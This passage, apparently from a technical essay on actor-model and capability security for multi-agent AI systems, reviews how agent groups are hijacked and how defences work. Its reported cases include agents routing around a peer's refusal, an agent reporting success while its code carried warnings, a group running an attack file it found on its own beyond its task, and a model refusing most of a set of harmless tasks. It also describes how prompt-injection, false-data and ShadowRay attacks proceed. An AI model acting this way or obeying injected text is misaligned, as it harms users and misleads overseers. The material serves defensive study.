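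Suppose the office wants to use a contract-reading program from an outside supplier. Miller and Shapiro's method has three steps:

1. The supplier puts the program's code into a factory, using a factory maker that both sides rely on. The factory contains code and no addresses, and the factory maker gives it an unforgeable stamp, which does much the same job as Hewitt's archetype.
2. The office accepts the factory only if it has the stamp.
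3. The office uses the factory to create a contract reader, and chooses every address that the reader starts with. It might supply only the contract and an actor to receive the answer.

The new reader has no address for its maker and can get one only from something the office connected it to. This limits what the reader can do through messages, but not through covert channels.

Critics also raised a military case, in which a program with secret clearance may send information to one with top secret clearance but must receive nothing back. In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that ordinary capability systems could not enforce this rule, because the lower program could send a capability through the one-way channel and the higher program could use it to send secrets down. Kain and Landwehr repeated the claim in 1987, supporting it only by citing and summarising Boebert, and Gong cited Boebert's result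 in 1989. Boebert later described his paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

Miller and Shapiro block the attack with a data diode, which stores a single integer. The lower program gets an actor that can only write the integer, and the higher program gets one that can only read it. Neither actor passes on an address. An analysis of the arrows alone would still find a possible route for a capability, because the arrows show that the parts are connected but not that the diode accepts only integers.

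The old objection was right about some systems. Miller mentions Cal-TSS, an early capability system that let an actor give access to a recipient it couldn't reach. He writes that capabilities could not solve Lampson's problem without a rule against this. The objection also holds between machines that rely only on cryptography. Their addresses are strings of bits, so any channel that carries data can also carry a capability, and Miller accepts that no access scheme can stop Boebert's attack in that setting.

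Confinement also works only on a program that the customer starts. If the supplier already runs the service on its own computers, the customer can't tell what else the service is connected to. The same problem arises when an AI agent calls a language model on a vendor's servers. The office can control which actors the agent contacts, but their addresses don't show where the text goes after it reaches the vendor.

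### What an analyst can calculate

Pessimism about tracking the spread of rights often goes back to a 1976 paper by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman. They represented a system as a table of who holds which rights over what, with rules for changing the table. They showed that for some sets of rules, no algorithm can always determine whether someone will eventually gain a particular right. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread this as a result about every system. It shows that designing rules with this defect is possible and, in their words, "depressingly easy". They cite at least three protection systems for which researchers have proved that such an algorithm exists.

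The take-grant model represents rights as arrows in a graph. If A has a "take" right over B, A may copy any right that B holds. If A has a "grant" right over B, A may give B any right that A holds. Participants can also create new objects and give up rights. In 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder published an algorithm that analyzes how rights can spread, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Bishop and Snyder extended the analysis to the flow of information in 1979, and their work inspired Miller's distinction between permission and authority.

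Actors have nothing like the "take" right, because an actor can't pull an address out of another actor that doesn't send it. But in the worst case, every actor sends everything it can. By the connectivity proof, a computer can then find the answer by following the arrows and checking whether two actors are in the same group, which is easy even for a very large system.

An analyst can bound influence as well as contact. In Miller's notation, EA is the set of pairs in which the first actor will at some point be able to affect the second, TA is the bound on it from the arrows alone, and BA is the tighter bound that also uses some of the actors' code:

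EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If a pair is missing from BA or TA, it is missing from EA too, so the analyst can rely on its absence. A pair that appears in BA or TA may or may not be in EA. Miller mentions SCOLL, a tool by Spiessens, Jaradin and Van Roy that calculates bounds of the middle kind.

The arrows alone can't rule out that a supplier's web page could cause the office to email an outsider, because the page could influence the planner. Giving the web reader a filtering forwarder doesn't change this, since the planner can still email anyone. But suppose the launcher gives the planner a forwarder that accepts only company recipients instead of the mail sender's address, no other actor holds that address, and there is no route to email outside the drawing. If an analyst reads the code of the forwarder and the mail sender and finds that neither ever gives out the mail sender's address, the analyst can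 rule out such an email, even assuming the worst about the planner's language model.

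## Do actor languages and runtimes enforce the isolation?

The connectivity bound holds only if the runtime enforces the locality rule, and most popular actor runtimes don't. Their designers mainly wanted to contain faults, so that when one actor crashes, the others keep running. Containing hostile code is harder, because an attacker looks for gaps that a buggy program would almost never hit by accident.

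Suppose the seven actors in the office run in Erlang, one of the oldest actor languages still in wide use. Erlang is very good at containing crashes, so if the web reader crashes on a badly formed page, the planner keeps working. But if an attacker controls the web reader's code, that code can call a single built-in function to get the address of every actor on the machine, including the payment service.

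How much this matters for an AI agent depends on whether the agent can run code. A language model only produces text. If the software around it can turn that text only into calls to four fixed tools, the model cannot call Erlang's built-in functions. But many agents can write and run their own programs, which can do whatever the runtime allows. A malicious library inside the agent would have the same access.

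To contain hostile code, a runtime needs four properties:

- **Private memory:** an actor can't read or change another actor's data except by sending it a message.
- **Unforgeable addresses:** an actor can't guess an address, construct one or look one up.
- **No ambient authority:** an actor can't open files or network connections unless it holds an address for them.
- **Limits between machines:** a hostile machine can use only the addresses that other machines have given it.

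### Erlang and Elixir

Ericsson developed Erlang in the 1980s for telephone exchanges, where a fault in one call must not cut off the others. Elixir, a newer language, runs on the same virtual machine. Both call their actors processes. Each process has its own heap, the area of memory that holds its data, and the runtime copies most messages from one heap to another. Processes share large blocks of binary data but cannot change them.

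This protects memory well against accidents. It is weaker against an attacker, because any process can read the messages waiting in another's queue by calling a debugging function. Any process can also change a shared data table that a programmer has marked as public.

Addresses offer even less protection. The function `processes()` lists every process in the machine's runtime, and another function turns text such as `<0.102.0>` into a working address. Many processes also register a name, such as `mail_sender`, that others in the same runtime can look up, and a separate module, `global`, registers names across connected runtimes. Any process can open files, run operating-system commands or kill another process. In the office, each of the seven actors could find the other six, so there would be 42 possible links, as with unprotected shared memory, instead of 22.

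Moving the accounts agent to another machine wouldn't necessarily help. Each running copy of the Erlang runtime is called a node, and two nodes can connect if they have the same cookie, a shared secret. Erlang's documentation describes the cookie as security "against accidental misuse", such as connecting to the wrong group of nodes. The cookie check isn't cryptographically secure, and connected nodes communicate in clear text by default.

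Once connected, a node can start a process on any other node and choose which function that process runs. By default, a node that joins one member of a cluster also connects to the rest. The documentation warns that an attacker who reaches an unprotected node may gain complete access to that node and, through it, the cluster.

Nodes can also be easy to find. According to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Distribution Protocol and EPMD*, they accept connections on all of a machine's network interfaces by default, and a helper program lists the known nodes for anyone who asks. Operators can require TLS, the protocol that secures websites, to encrypt connections and check certificates. This blocks nodes without a valid certificate, but any node that has one still gets full access.

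### Akka on the Java virtual machine

Akka and its open-source fork, Apache Pekko, run on the Java virtual machine, and their actors share one heap. A message between actors on the same machine usually contains a reference to an object instead of a copy. If the web reader sends the planner a list of delivery times and keeps its own reference, either actor can change the list without sending a message to the other.

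A programmer can also expose an actor's state by accident. Suppose a bank account actor starts a background task that updates the balance. The task runs on another thread, so it may change the balance while the actor is handling a withdrawal. The program can then lose a withdrawal, just as Lee's threads could. Akka's and Apache Pekko's documentation both tell programmers not to expose an actor's internal state to other threads, but the compiler doesn't check that they follow this rule.

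Java code can't make up a reference to an object, so references would be a good basis for unforgeable addresses. But Akka's older interface lets an actor find others by path, such as `/user/mail-sender`, and its newer interface has a registry that any actor can search. Actors can also open files and network connections directly. Java used to have a security manager that could deny chosen code this kind of access, but Java 24 permanently disabled it in 2025.

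By default, an Akka system accepts any message from another machine to any of its actors, including one that shuts the system down. Its untrusted mode drops remote commands to stop actors, kill them or deploy new ones. It also drops messages that look up their target by path, unless an operator has approved the path. Other messages still reach whichever actor the remote machine selects, even if no one gave it that actor's address.

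Akka's *Remote Security* and Apache Pekko's *Remote Security* both describe mutual authentication as the default when operators turn on TLS, so each machine checks the other's certificate. The certificate doesn't show which actor sent a message, so if the planner and the accounts agent share a machine, the payment service's machine can't tell them apart by certificate.

### Orleans and Dapr

Orleans, an actor framework that Microsoft has used in production since 2011, calls an actor a grain and identifies it by a type and a key. Microsoft's *Grain identity* gives the example `shoppingcart/bob65`. A program that supplies the type and key gets a working reference, so no other actor has to pass it one.

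This is convenient because the reference stays valid when a server crashes or the grain moves to another machine. But anyone who can run code in the system and knows a customer's username may be able to work out the address of that customer's shopping cart. Random keys would be harder to guess, but programmers often use a well-known key such as "default" when a system needs only one grain of some type. An office is likely to have only one payment service, so its key may be easy to guess.

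Orleans protects memory better than Akka does. Microsoft's *Serialization of immutable types in Orleans* explains that the runtime copies everything in a request before delivering it. Programmers can save time by marking data as immutable, which skips the copy. Two grains on the same server may then share the data, and the runtime relies on neither grain changing it.

Orleans is meant to run inside a trusted network. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises developers to put a separate front end between Orleans and the internet. Microsoft's *Orleans Transport Layer Security (TLS)* describes how operators can also configure Orleans servers and clients to authenticate one another.

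Dapr, an open-source system for connecting applications, also lets callers address an actor by its type and key. According to Dapr's actor documentation, the key can be any string, and the first request to an actor activates it. A guessed address can therefore work even if nobody has used it before. However, Dapr confines actor calls to a namespace, a separate area that an operator sets up for a group of applications.

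Dapr runs a helper program called a sidecar next to each application, and requests between applications pass through the sidecars. By default the sidecars authenticate each other, but according to its *Security* documentation, Dapr bases all access control on the identity of the application, which may contain thousands of actors. The actors' data is stored in a database, and any program with the database's password may be able to change the data without sending the actors a message.

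Dapr 1.18, released in June 2026, includes access policies for workflows (Dapr, 2026). A workflow is a sequence of steps, called activities, that Dapr runs using actors. Dapr's *How-To* describes a policy that lets a checkout application charge a card only if its signed history shows a completed fraud check. This is stricter than a list of allowed callers, because it also depends on what the caller has already done.

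The policies cover workflows and activities but not ordinary actors, and Dapr allows all calls within the namespace until an operator loads a policy. A policy also cannot block calls within a single application. If the planner and the accounts agent were in the same application, no workflow policy could stop the planner from starting a payment workflow there.

### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

Ray runs Python programs across many machines and is popular for training and running AI models. Each actor runs in its own operating-system process, which keeps ordinary bugs in one actor from corrupting another's memory. But any program in a Ray cluster can look up named actors, and Ray runs whatever code it receives and isn't designed to isolate one job from another. Ray's *Security* page tells developers to enforce isolation outside the cluster and to use separate clusters for jobs that must be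 isolated from each other.

Ray sends Python objects between processes in a format called cloudpickle, and data in this format can contain instructions that run when the recipient unpacks it. A malicious message could therefore take over an actor before the actor's own code could reject it.

Open-source Ray had no built-in authentication for its dashboard or job-submission interface until November 2025, according to *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), published by Anyscale, the company that develops Ray. Anyone who could reach that interface over the network could run programs on the cluster. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers were doing this to steal secrets and mine cryptocurrency, and named the attacks ShadowRay. Ray's developers disputed that the missing authentication was a vulnerability, since they had designed Ray for closed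 networks.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a second campaign by different attackers. They work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks. In their account, the attack worked like this:

1. The attackers sent small test jobs to Ray servers across the internet. Each job told the server to contact an address that the attackers were watching, so vulnerable servers revealed themselves.
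2. The attackers submitted larger jobs to those servers and used the error messages in Ray's logs to fix the ones that failed.
3. They used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster.
4. The program counted the processors and used about 60% of them, to avoid attracting attention while it mined cryptocurrency.

Oligo discovered the campaign in early November 2025 but found evidence that it could have started in September 2024. When GitLab removed the account distributing the malware, the attackers moved to GitHub within days.

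Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at over 200,000 in one passage and over 230,000 in another, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Both figures include decoys set up by security researchers, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised.

The attackers used Ray's ordinary functions, which didn't require authentication, so they didn't have to break any barrier between actors. Ray has since added a token, a secret that users and machines must present. According to Ray's documentation, it is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. The token helps keep strangers out, but it doesn't expire, and everyone who uses a cluster has the same one, so it can't separate a compromised AI agent from other programs in the cluster.

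### Languages built for hostile code

E, the language with the Swiss numbers, has all four properties. Later projects such as Spritely Goblins, a system for programs that cooperate across a network, have adopted many of its ideas. *The Heart of Spritely* sums up Goblins' security model as "If you don't have it, you can't use it." Goblins objects can send messages to objects on other machines, and the system's designers assume that the network as a whole is hostile.

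Goblins also limits the damage from some faults. If an object increases a counter and then fails while handling the same message, the runtime restores the counter's earlier value. Its protection against code on the same machine is less complete. One version uses Guile, a dialect of the programming language Scheme, and ordinary Guile code can open files and run other programs. Anyone running a stranger's code in the same process would also need to restrict which Guile functions that code could call.

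JavaScript code can't forge references to objects, but the libraries in a program normally share built-in objects that any of them can change. A hostile library could, for example, replace the function that adds items to lists and then see every item that other code adds. Hardened JavaScript freezes the built-in objects before it loads untrusted code. It then runs that code in a compartment, which starts with only the powers its creator supplies, so a web reader has no network access unless someone grants it.

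Compartments on the same thread still share its processing time, so one that loops forever can keep the others from running. Hardened JavaScript also needs a separate protocol, similar to E's, to extend its protection to other machines.

### How Pony's types prevent data races

Pony is an actor language whose compiler checks how actors share memory. A data race occurs when two actors access the same data at the same time and at least one of them changes it. Erlang avoids most races by copying messages, which takes time. Pony instead lets actors pass references to the same memory but restricts what each actor can do with it.

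Every reference in Pony has one of six labels, known as reference capabilities, and an actor can send only three of them to another actor:

| Label | What a holder can do | Why two actors can't race |
|---|---|---|
| `iso` | Read and change the data | Only one actor at a time can use the data |
| `val` | Read the data | No actor can change the data |
| `tag` | Identify an object, or send messages if it is an actor | The holder can neither read nor change the data |

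Suppose the web reader downloads a page and sends it to the planner as an `iso`. The web reader has to give up its own reference, and the program won't compile if the web reader's code uses the page afterwards. If both actors need the page, the web reader can make it a `val`, and then neither can change it. The other three labels allow various kinds of access within a single actor, and the compiler rejects code that sends references with those labels to another actor. Two actors therefore can never have access to the same data while one of them can change it.

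These labels prevent races, but they don't control whether the web reader can use the internet. Pony uses separate capability objects for that, which are much closer to the capabilities in Miller's model. A program's first actor receives an object that represents all of the program's outside access. The standard library will open a file or a network connection for an actor only if the actor supplies this object or a narrower one made from it.

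The narrower objects can still grant too much access. The standard object for outgoing connections lets its holder connect to any address, including the payment service's. To prevent that, a developer could keep the object in an actor that allows connections only to certain suppliers.

Code written in C can get around both kinds of check, because it can change memory and call the operating system directly. Pony's compiler has an option that limits which packages may call C code. The protection also requires compiling untrusted code with a trusted compiler, since a program that arrives already compiled may never have been checked. Pony has no built-in way to send messages to actors on other machines.

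### Actors compiled to WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs, originally designed for web browsers. Programs in many languages, including C and Rust, can be compiled to it. Each running copy of a program, called an instance, normally has its own memory. The runtime treats any memory address the program uses as a position within that memory and stops the program if the position is out of range. A C program might still corrupt its own data, but it can't reach another instance's data.

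An instance also starts without access to files or the network. It can call only the functions that its host, the software running it, supplies. The host can thus apply much the same rule as Miller's loader isolation to programs without needing their source code.

Lunatic, an actor runtime modelled on Erlang, gives each actor its own WebAssembly instance. An actor that creates another can limit the new actor's memory, processing time and file access. Separate instances are slower than Erlang processes in one shared runtime, but they protect much better against hostile code.

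WebAssembly doesn't provide the rest of the actor model. If the host supplies a function that sends a message to any actor by number, an instance can try every number. The WebAssembly Component Model, a newer standard for connecting programs, can avoid this by giving an instance a handle instead. A handle is a number that works only with the instance's own table of resources, much like the numbers an operating system gives a program for its open files.

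| System | Private memory | Unforgeable addresses | No ambient authority | Limits between machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlang and Elixir | Against accidents | No | No | Full access once connected |
| Akka and Pekko | If programmers follow the rules | No | No | Untrusted mode blocks some messages |
| Orleans | Copies messages by default | No, callers supply a key | No | Optional authentication of machines |
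| Dapr | Between applications | No, callers supply a key | No | Rules for applications, not single actors |
| Ray | Separate processes | No, programs can look up names | No | One token for the whole cluster |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spritely Goblins | Yes, if untrusted code runs in a sandbox | Yes, with the same condition | Only in a sandbox | Yes |
| Hardened JavaScript | Yes, if code shares only hardened objects | Yes | Yes, in a compartment | Needs a separate protocol |
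| Pony | Yes, without C code | Yes, without C code | Yes, without C code | None built in |
| WebAssembly | Yes | Depends on the host | Yes, until the host supplies access | Depends on the host |

### Making the bound hold in a common runtime

Developers don't have to abandon Erlang or Ray to get the bound. They can put the untrusted parts in sandboxes and control the connections between them. For the office, this would take five changes:

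1. Each AI agent, with any code it can write, runs in its own sandbox, such as a WebAssembly instance or a virtual machine. The sandbox contains no passwords, cluster cookies or tokens, and has no direct access to files or the network.
2. The sandbox's only connection is to a gateway, a piece of ordinary code that delivers messages. The gateway keeps a separate table of addresses for each agent. The planner can ask it to send a message to "calendar" only if its own table has an entry with that label.
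3. The gateway adds an entry to an agent's table only when the locality rule allows it, and treats a name such as "payment service" in a message as plain text.
4. Messages use a plain data format that can't contain instructions to run.
5. Gateways on machines that don't trust each other use a protocol like E's instead of joining the same cluster.

If an agent can only choose from a fixed set of tools, the software that carries out its tool calls can serve as the gateway, and the agent may not need its own sandbox. Ordinary actors such as the calendar and the web reader need to be isolated in the same way as the agents, or developers have to trust their code. A web reader running outside a sandbox could look up the payment service in Erlang's list of processes, regardless of what the planner's table contained.

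With these changes, the office again has at most 22 links, provided that the gateway works correctly and the web reader can't reach the payment service over the internet. The gateway can contact every actor, so it has to count as part of the runtime and the trusted computing base. A seemingly harmless addition to the gateway, such as a directory where any agent can look up any service by name, could undo the separation, because the planner could use it to get the payment service's address.

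## What harm can travel through a permitted message?

Even a gateway that works perfectly checks only where a message goes. The planner holds the mail sender's address, so the gateway delivers the planner's harmful requests along with its useful ones. An outsider who can influence those requests doesn't need to hold the address. The planner would then be a confused deputy, the computer security term for a component tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

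### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. About eleven years earlier, Tymshare had lost billing records like this:

1. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They could name a file to receive extra output for debugging.
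2. The compiler also recorded statistics about how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in the compiler's own directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to files there.
3. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

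The compiler's code was correct when programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking file names wouldn't have been a good fix, because customers had legitimate reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. Tymshare instead added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. But some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and not all of these concerned files.

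Hardy concluded that the compiler should have used capabilities. It would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, and typing the file's name would have no effect.

The office's planner becomes a confused deputy even though it already works with capabilities and every message uses an allowed link. The web reader passes on a sentence planted in a web page, and the planner then has the mail sender email out the calendar.

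Hardy's solution requires the customer to hand over a capability instead of a name, and the compiler's code to fix which capability it uses for which job. Neither condition holds here, because a web page supplies only text, and the planner's language model reads that text before deciding how to use the planner's addresses.

Developers can recover part of the benefit, for example by making the mail sender accept only the addresses of mailbox actors as recipients and reject typed email addresses. A stranger's email address planted on a page would then be useless, though the page might still get the planner to send the calendar to the wrong colleague.

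### Hijacking a group of agents

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested whether hostile content could redirect a whole group of agents in this way. They used three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with mostly default settings. A typical group included an agent that read files, one that browsed the web and one that ran code. In most groups, an agent called an orchestrator chose which agent acted next.

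The user made a harmless request, such as asking what a file or web page contained. The content included a false error report that steered the group of agents towards running the attacker's program. In most tests, that program would have given the attacker remote control of the user's computer, so the researchers changed the agent that ran code to record the attempt instead of running the program. They tested three styles of error report with two wordings of the user's request, running each combination ten times.

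The table gives the success rates when the attack began on a web page and continued through a downloaded file. The three AutoGen rows differ in how the system chose the next agent.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
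| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues give averages of 45% to 64% for the five systems, but the per-model rates for AutoGen average 67% to 77%. The paper's AutoGen averages for web pages and local files seem to be swapped.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on its form. A single web page containing both the false report and the program succeeded about 20% of the time on average in AutoGen. A screenshot of the attack text succeeded 27% to 36% of the time, even though the page had no text for a program to read. Attacks that started from a local file succeeded up to 97% of the time in AutoGen but almost never in MetaGPT. In Crew AI, the researchers also tried a multi-step attack to steal personal data, which succeeded 3% to 65% of the time, depending on the models and on whether the attack came from a file or a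 web page.

By comparison, three known templates for prompt injection succeeded at most 1% of the time. When the user directly asked for the malicious action, GPT-4o never carried it out and refused 72% of the time, yet in MetaGPT the web page got the same model to run the program in 90% of trials. The Gemini models carried out about 40% of the direct requests.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish hijacking from prompt injection because hijacking targets the way agents coordinate. Under the broader definition of prompt injection, a false error report that steers a model also counts. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a model can resist several well-known attacks and fail against a new one.

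The attack also depended on which addresses the orchestrator held. A user who only wants to know what a file contains doesn't need an agent that can run programs, and without one the attacker's program could not have run. That protection isn't available to a user who wants the same group of agents to read files and write software.

### When one agent refuses

In some runs, an agent recognised the danger and the group did the harmful thing anyway. Triedman and colleagues describe several cases:

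- In Crew AI, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and resolved to read it safely. It practised on a dummy file, noticed that this wasn't the file the user wanted, went back to the original and had it run.
- In AutoGen, the agent responsible for writing code refused to produce a malicious program. The agent that read files then wrote one itself, with a comment warning that nobody should run it. A third agent ran it.
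- In other Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code.

A refusal controls only what the refusing agent does. The other agents keep their addresses, and an orchestrator built to work around failures may treat the refusal as another failure. In the third case, the orchestrator didn't need a workaround, because the warning was in the code and the orchestrator acted on the report of success.

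In another AutoGen run, the user asked only about a harmless file, and the group finished that task. It then explored the directory on its own, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that injected text can also copy itself from agent to agent. According to Triedman and colleagues, this led groups of agents using GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. In an actor system, such text could spread to every language model in a connected group, but it couldn't cross into a separate group through messages.

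### Newer models and newer attacks

The models in those tests are now old, and newer ones resist simple injected instructions much better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with a benchmark, MultiAgentDojo. They took an existing set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and divided its tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. They made 949 attack attempts on each model. Without added defence, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

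Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack.

Attackers can also supply false data instead of instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, 2026) tried both on a single agent using GPT-5.2. Only 0.2% of 935 attacks with injected instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks with false data disguised as trustworthy data. The false data leaves the user's task unchanged, so an agent that ignores strangers' instructions can still carry out that task in a way that serves the attacker.

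Two other papers tested groups of agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 routes for attacking such groups and tests them on a system of six agents. Four defences in the system's design together reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports much smaller trials. Attempts to extract a secret from agents in a group chat mostly failed. In one case an agent revealed it, but the other two didn't repeat it. In a separate system with a root agent and sub-agents, one prompt failed in all five runs, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three of five.

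### Why text is harder to check than a fixed format

An ordinary actor can rely on fixed message formats. A bank account actor might accept a withdrawal with an amount, a deposit with an amount, and a request for the balance, and it can reject anything else. A programmer can read the code that handles each kind of message to see what the actor will do. Adding "and ignore the withdrawal limit" to a message has no effect if the format has no place for the extra words.

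Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, list three ways in which agents that use language models break the assumptions behind older models of coordination:

- The same input can lead to different outputs.
- Messages in ordinary language have no formal type, so a recipient can expect only something roughly like the right message, most of the time.
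- The meaning can drift as agents restate a message, even when no single step contains an obvious error.

The connectivity bound still holds, but a tighter bound is harder to get because programmers can't list the kinds of message an agent accepts, and testing a message once doesn't show how the agent will respond the next time.

Structured data can still carry an attack if a language model reads it. Choi and colleagues describe an email tool that returns each email with the sender and body in separate fields. An attacker writes a body that looks like the end of one email and the start of another from a trusted colleague. The tool marks the attacker's punctuation as ordinary text, so a conventional program would still find one email, but a language model may read two and treat the second as the colleague's.

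Across six models, this kind of attack succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on data in JSON, a common structured format. On GPT-5.2, it still succeeded 38.8% of the time when the attack used dollar signs instead of quotation marks.

The researchers also demonstrated such attacks on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a stranger's comment appeared to come from a project's maintainer. In another, an agent merged malicious code after being misled into concluding that it had already reviewed a harmless version. The agents asked the user for approval first, but justified the request with the same false information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the problems.

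One simple defence adds a random string to each field name. The string works much like a Swiss number, because an attacker who can't guess it can't convincingly fake the field. In the agent tests, this reduced the success rate of false data from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a fake item to a list, such as a false payment in a bank statement. The agent totalled the whole list without checking which items had the right string.

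### Messages that can't hold a sentence

A stricter defence stops the sender from passing on free text. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, split an agent in two. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted material, and a privileged agent chooses the system's actions. The quarantined agent can send the privileged one only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list fixed in advance. The software enforces these types, so the restriction holds even if the quarantined agent misbehaves.

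They built three examples:

- A shopping agent turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
- A scheduling agent turns a stranger's emails into a list of suggested meeting times, each chosen from fixed slots.
- A bug-fixing agent turns a bug report into a category, an estimate of how large the repair is, and a list of suspicious places in the code, identified by file and line number.

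| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Harmless tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The restriction barely hindered the agent when a few numbers or times contained what it needed. It hindered bug fixing much more, because the explanation in a report often matters. Designing the messages can also take a lot of work. Jacob and colleagues did considerable testing before they settled on the bug-fixing format.

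In the office, the web reader could report a delivery date by choosing one of 20 suppliers and one of 31 days. That would allow only 620 possible reports, none of which could contain a request for the calendar. A developer could test the planner on all of them, though a language model might respond differently to the same report next time.

But any of those 620 reports could be false. A supplier's page could give the wrong date, and the planner would pass it on to the warehouse. Fake reviews could raise a product's score, and a misleading bug report could send the repair agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their definition of prompt injection, so their 0% figure doesn't cover it.

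ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes a less strict use of the idea in the company's own system for approving access to software. The system's quarantined agents usually turn a person's request into a choice from a list, but sometimes pass on a cleaned summary instead. That summary is still free text written by a model that has read the attacker's words, so an instruction could survive in it. The company doesn't report any measurements.

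### Values the planner can't read

Some tasks need free text. The office may want to send the warehouse a supplier's delivery note, which doesn't fit into dates and numbers. Simon Willison's dual LLM pattern of 2023 allows this by letting the planner handle text without reading it:

1. The planner asks a quarantined language model to extract the delivery note from the supplier's page. The quarantined model has no tools.
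2. Ordinary code stores the note and gives the planner only a label, such as "note 1".
3. The planner tells the mail sender to send "note 1" to the warehouse.
4. The code replaces the label with the text when it sends the email.

A planted request for the calendar may end up in the note, but the planner never reads the note. This also means the planner can't react to anything else in it. If the supplier writes that it has gone out of business, the planner will forward the note and keep placing orders.

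*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of related designs, including a simple one in which the agent fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An attacker who plants a calendar entry can't add another recipient or action, but can change the body of the email to anything.

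Choi and colleagues tested their false data against both designs. Planning in advance reduced the attacks' success rate only from 49.1% to 40.7%, while the dual LLM pattern reduced it to 25.0%. In the attacks that succeeded, the false data caused the quarantined model to store the wrong value under the right label. The planner then used that value as planned.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds checks on how an agent uses such values. It combines the dual LLM pattern with information-flow tracking. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, a privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the task. Special software runs the program, and a quarantined model processes any untrusted text. The software tracks information flow by recording the sources of every value, including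 values computed from other values, and checks those sources against a security policy before each tool call.

Suppose someone asks the planner to email this week's calendar to the contact named on a supplier's page. The program reads the calendar, has the quarantined model find the contact's email address and then calls the mail sender. The page can't add a step to the program, but it can supply an attacker's address. The dual LLM pattern alone would send the email to that address, while an added policy could block it because the calendar is private and the address came from an untrusted page.

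CaMeL uses the word "capabilities" for labels that record where a value came from and who may read it. A capability in Miller's sense instead lets its holder use an actor. The two work well together, since Miller's capabilities limit which actors the planner can contact and CaMeL's labels limit what it can send them.

Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL with policies in two modes. In the normal mode, 23.1% of the attacks with false data still succeeded, almost as many as with no policies. They traced this to a bug that dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. The strict mode also tracks indirect influence, such as when a value depends on which branch of the program ran. It stopped all the attacks, but only 36.5% of harmless tasks were completed, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

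Progent, a system that checks tool calls against policies but doesn't track data, was in between. It let 22.2% of the attacks through and completed 81.4% of the harmless tasks.

Even correct tracking doesn't show whether data from an approved source is true. A policy that lets suppliers' delivery dates go to the warehouse also lets false ones through. Writing the policies is hard too, because someone has to decide for each tool which data may go where.

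### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving it to every agent in a group doesn't protect the group. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL but no security policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the information to an outsider.

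1. The database agent retrieved the records. Its privileged model never saw them, so its program didn't change.
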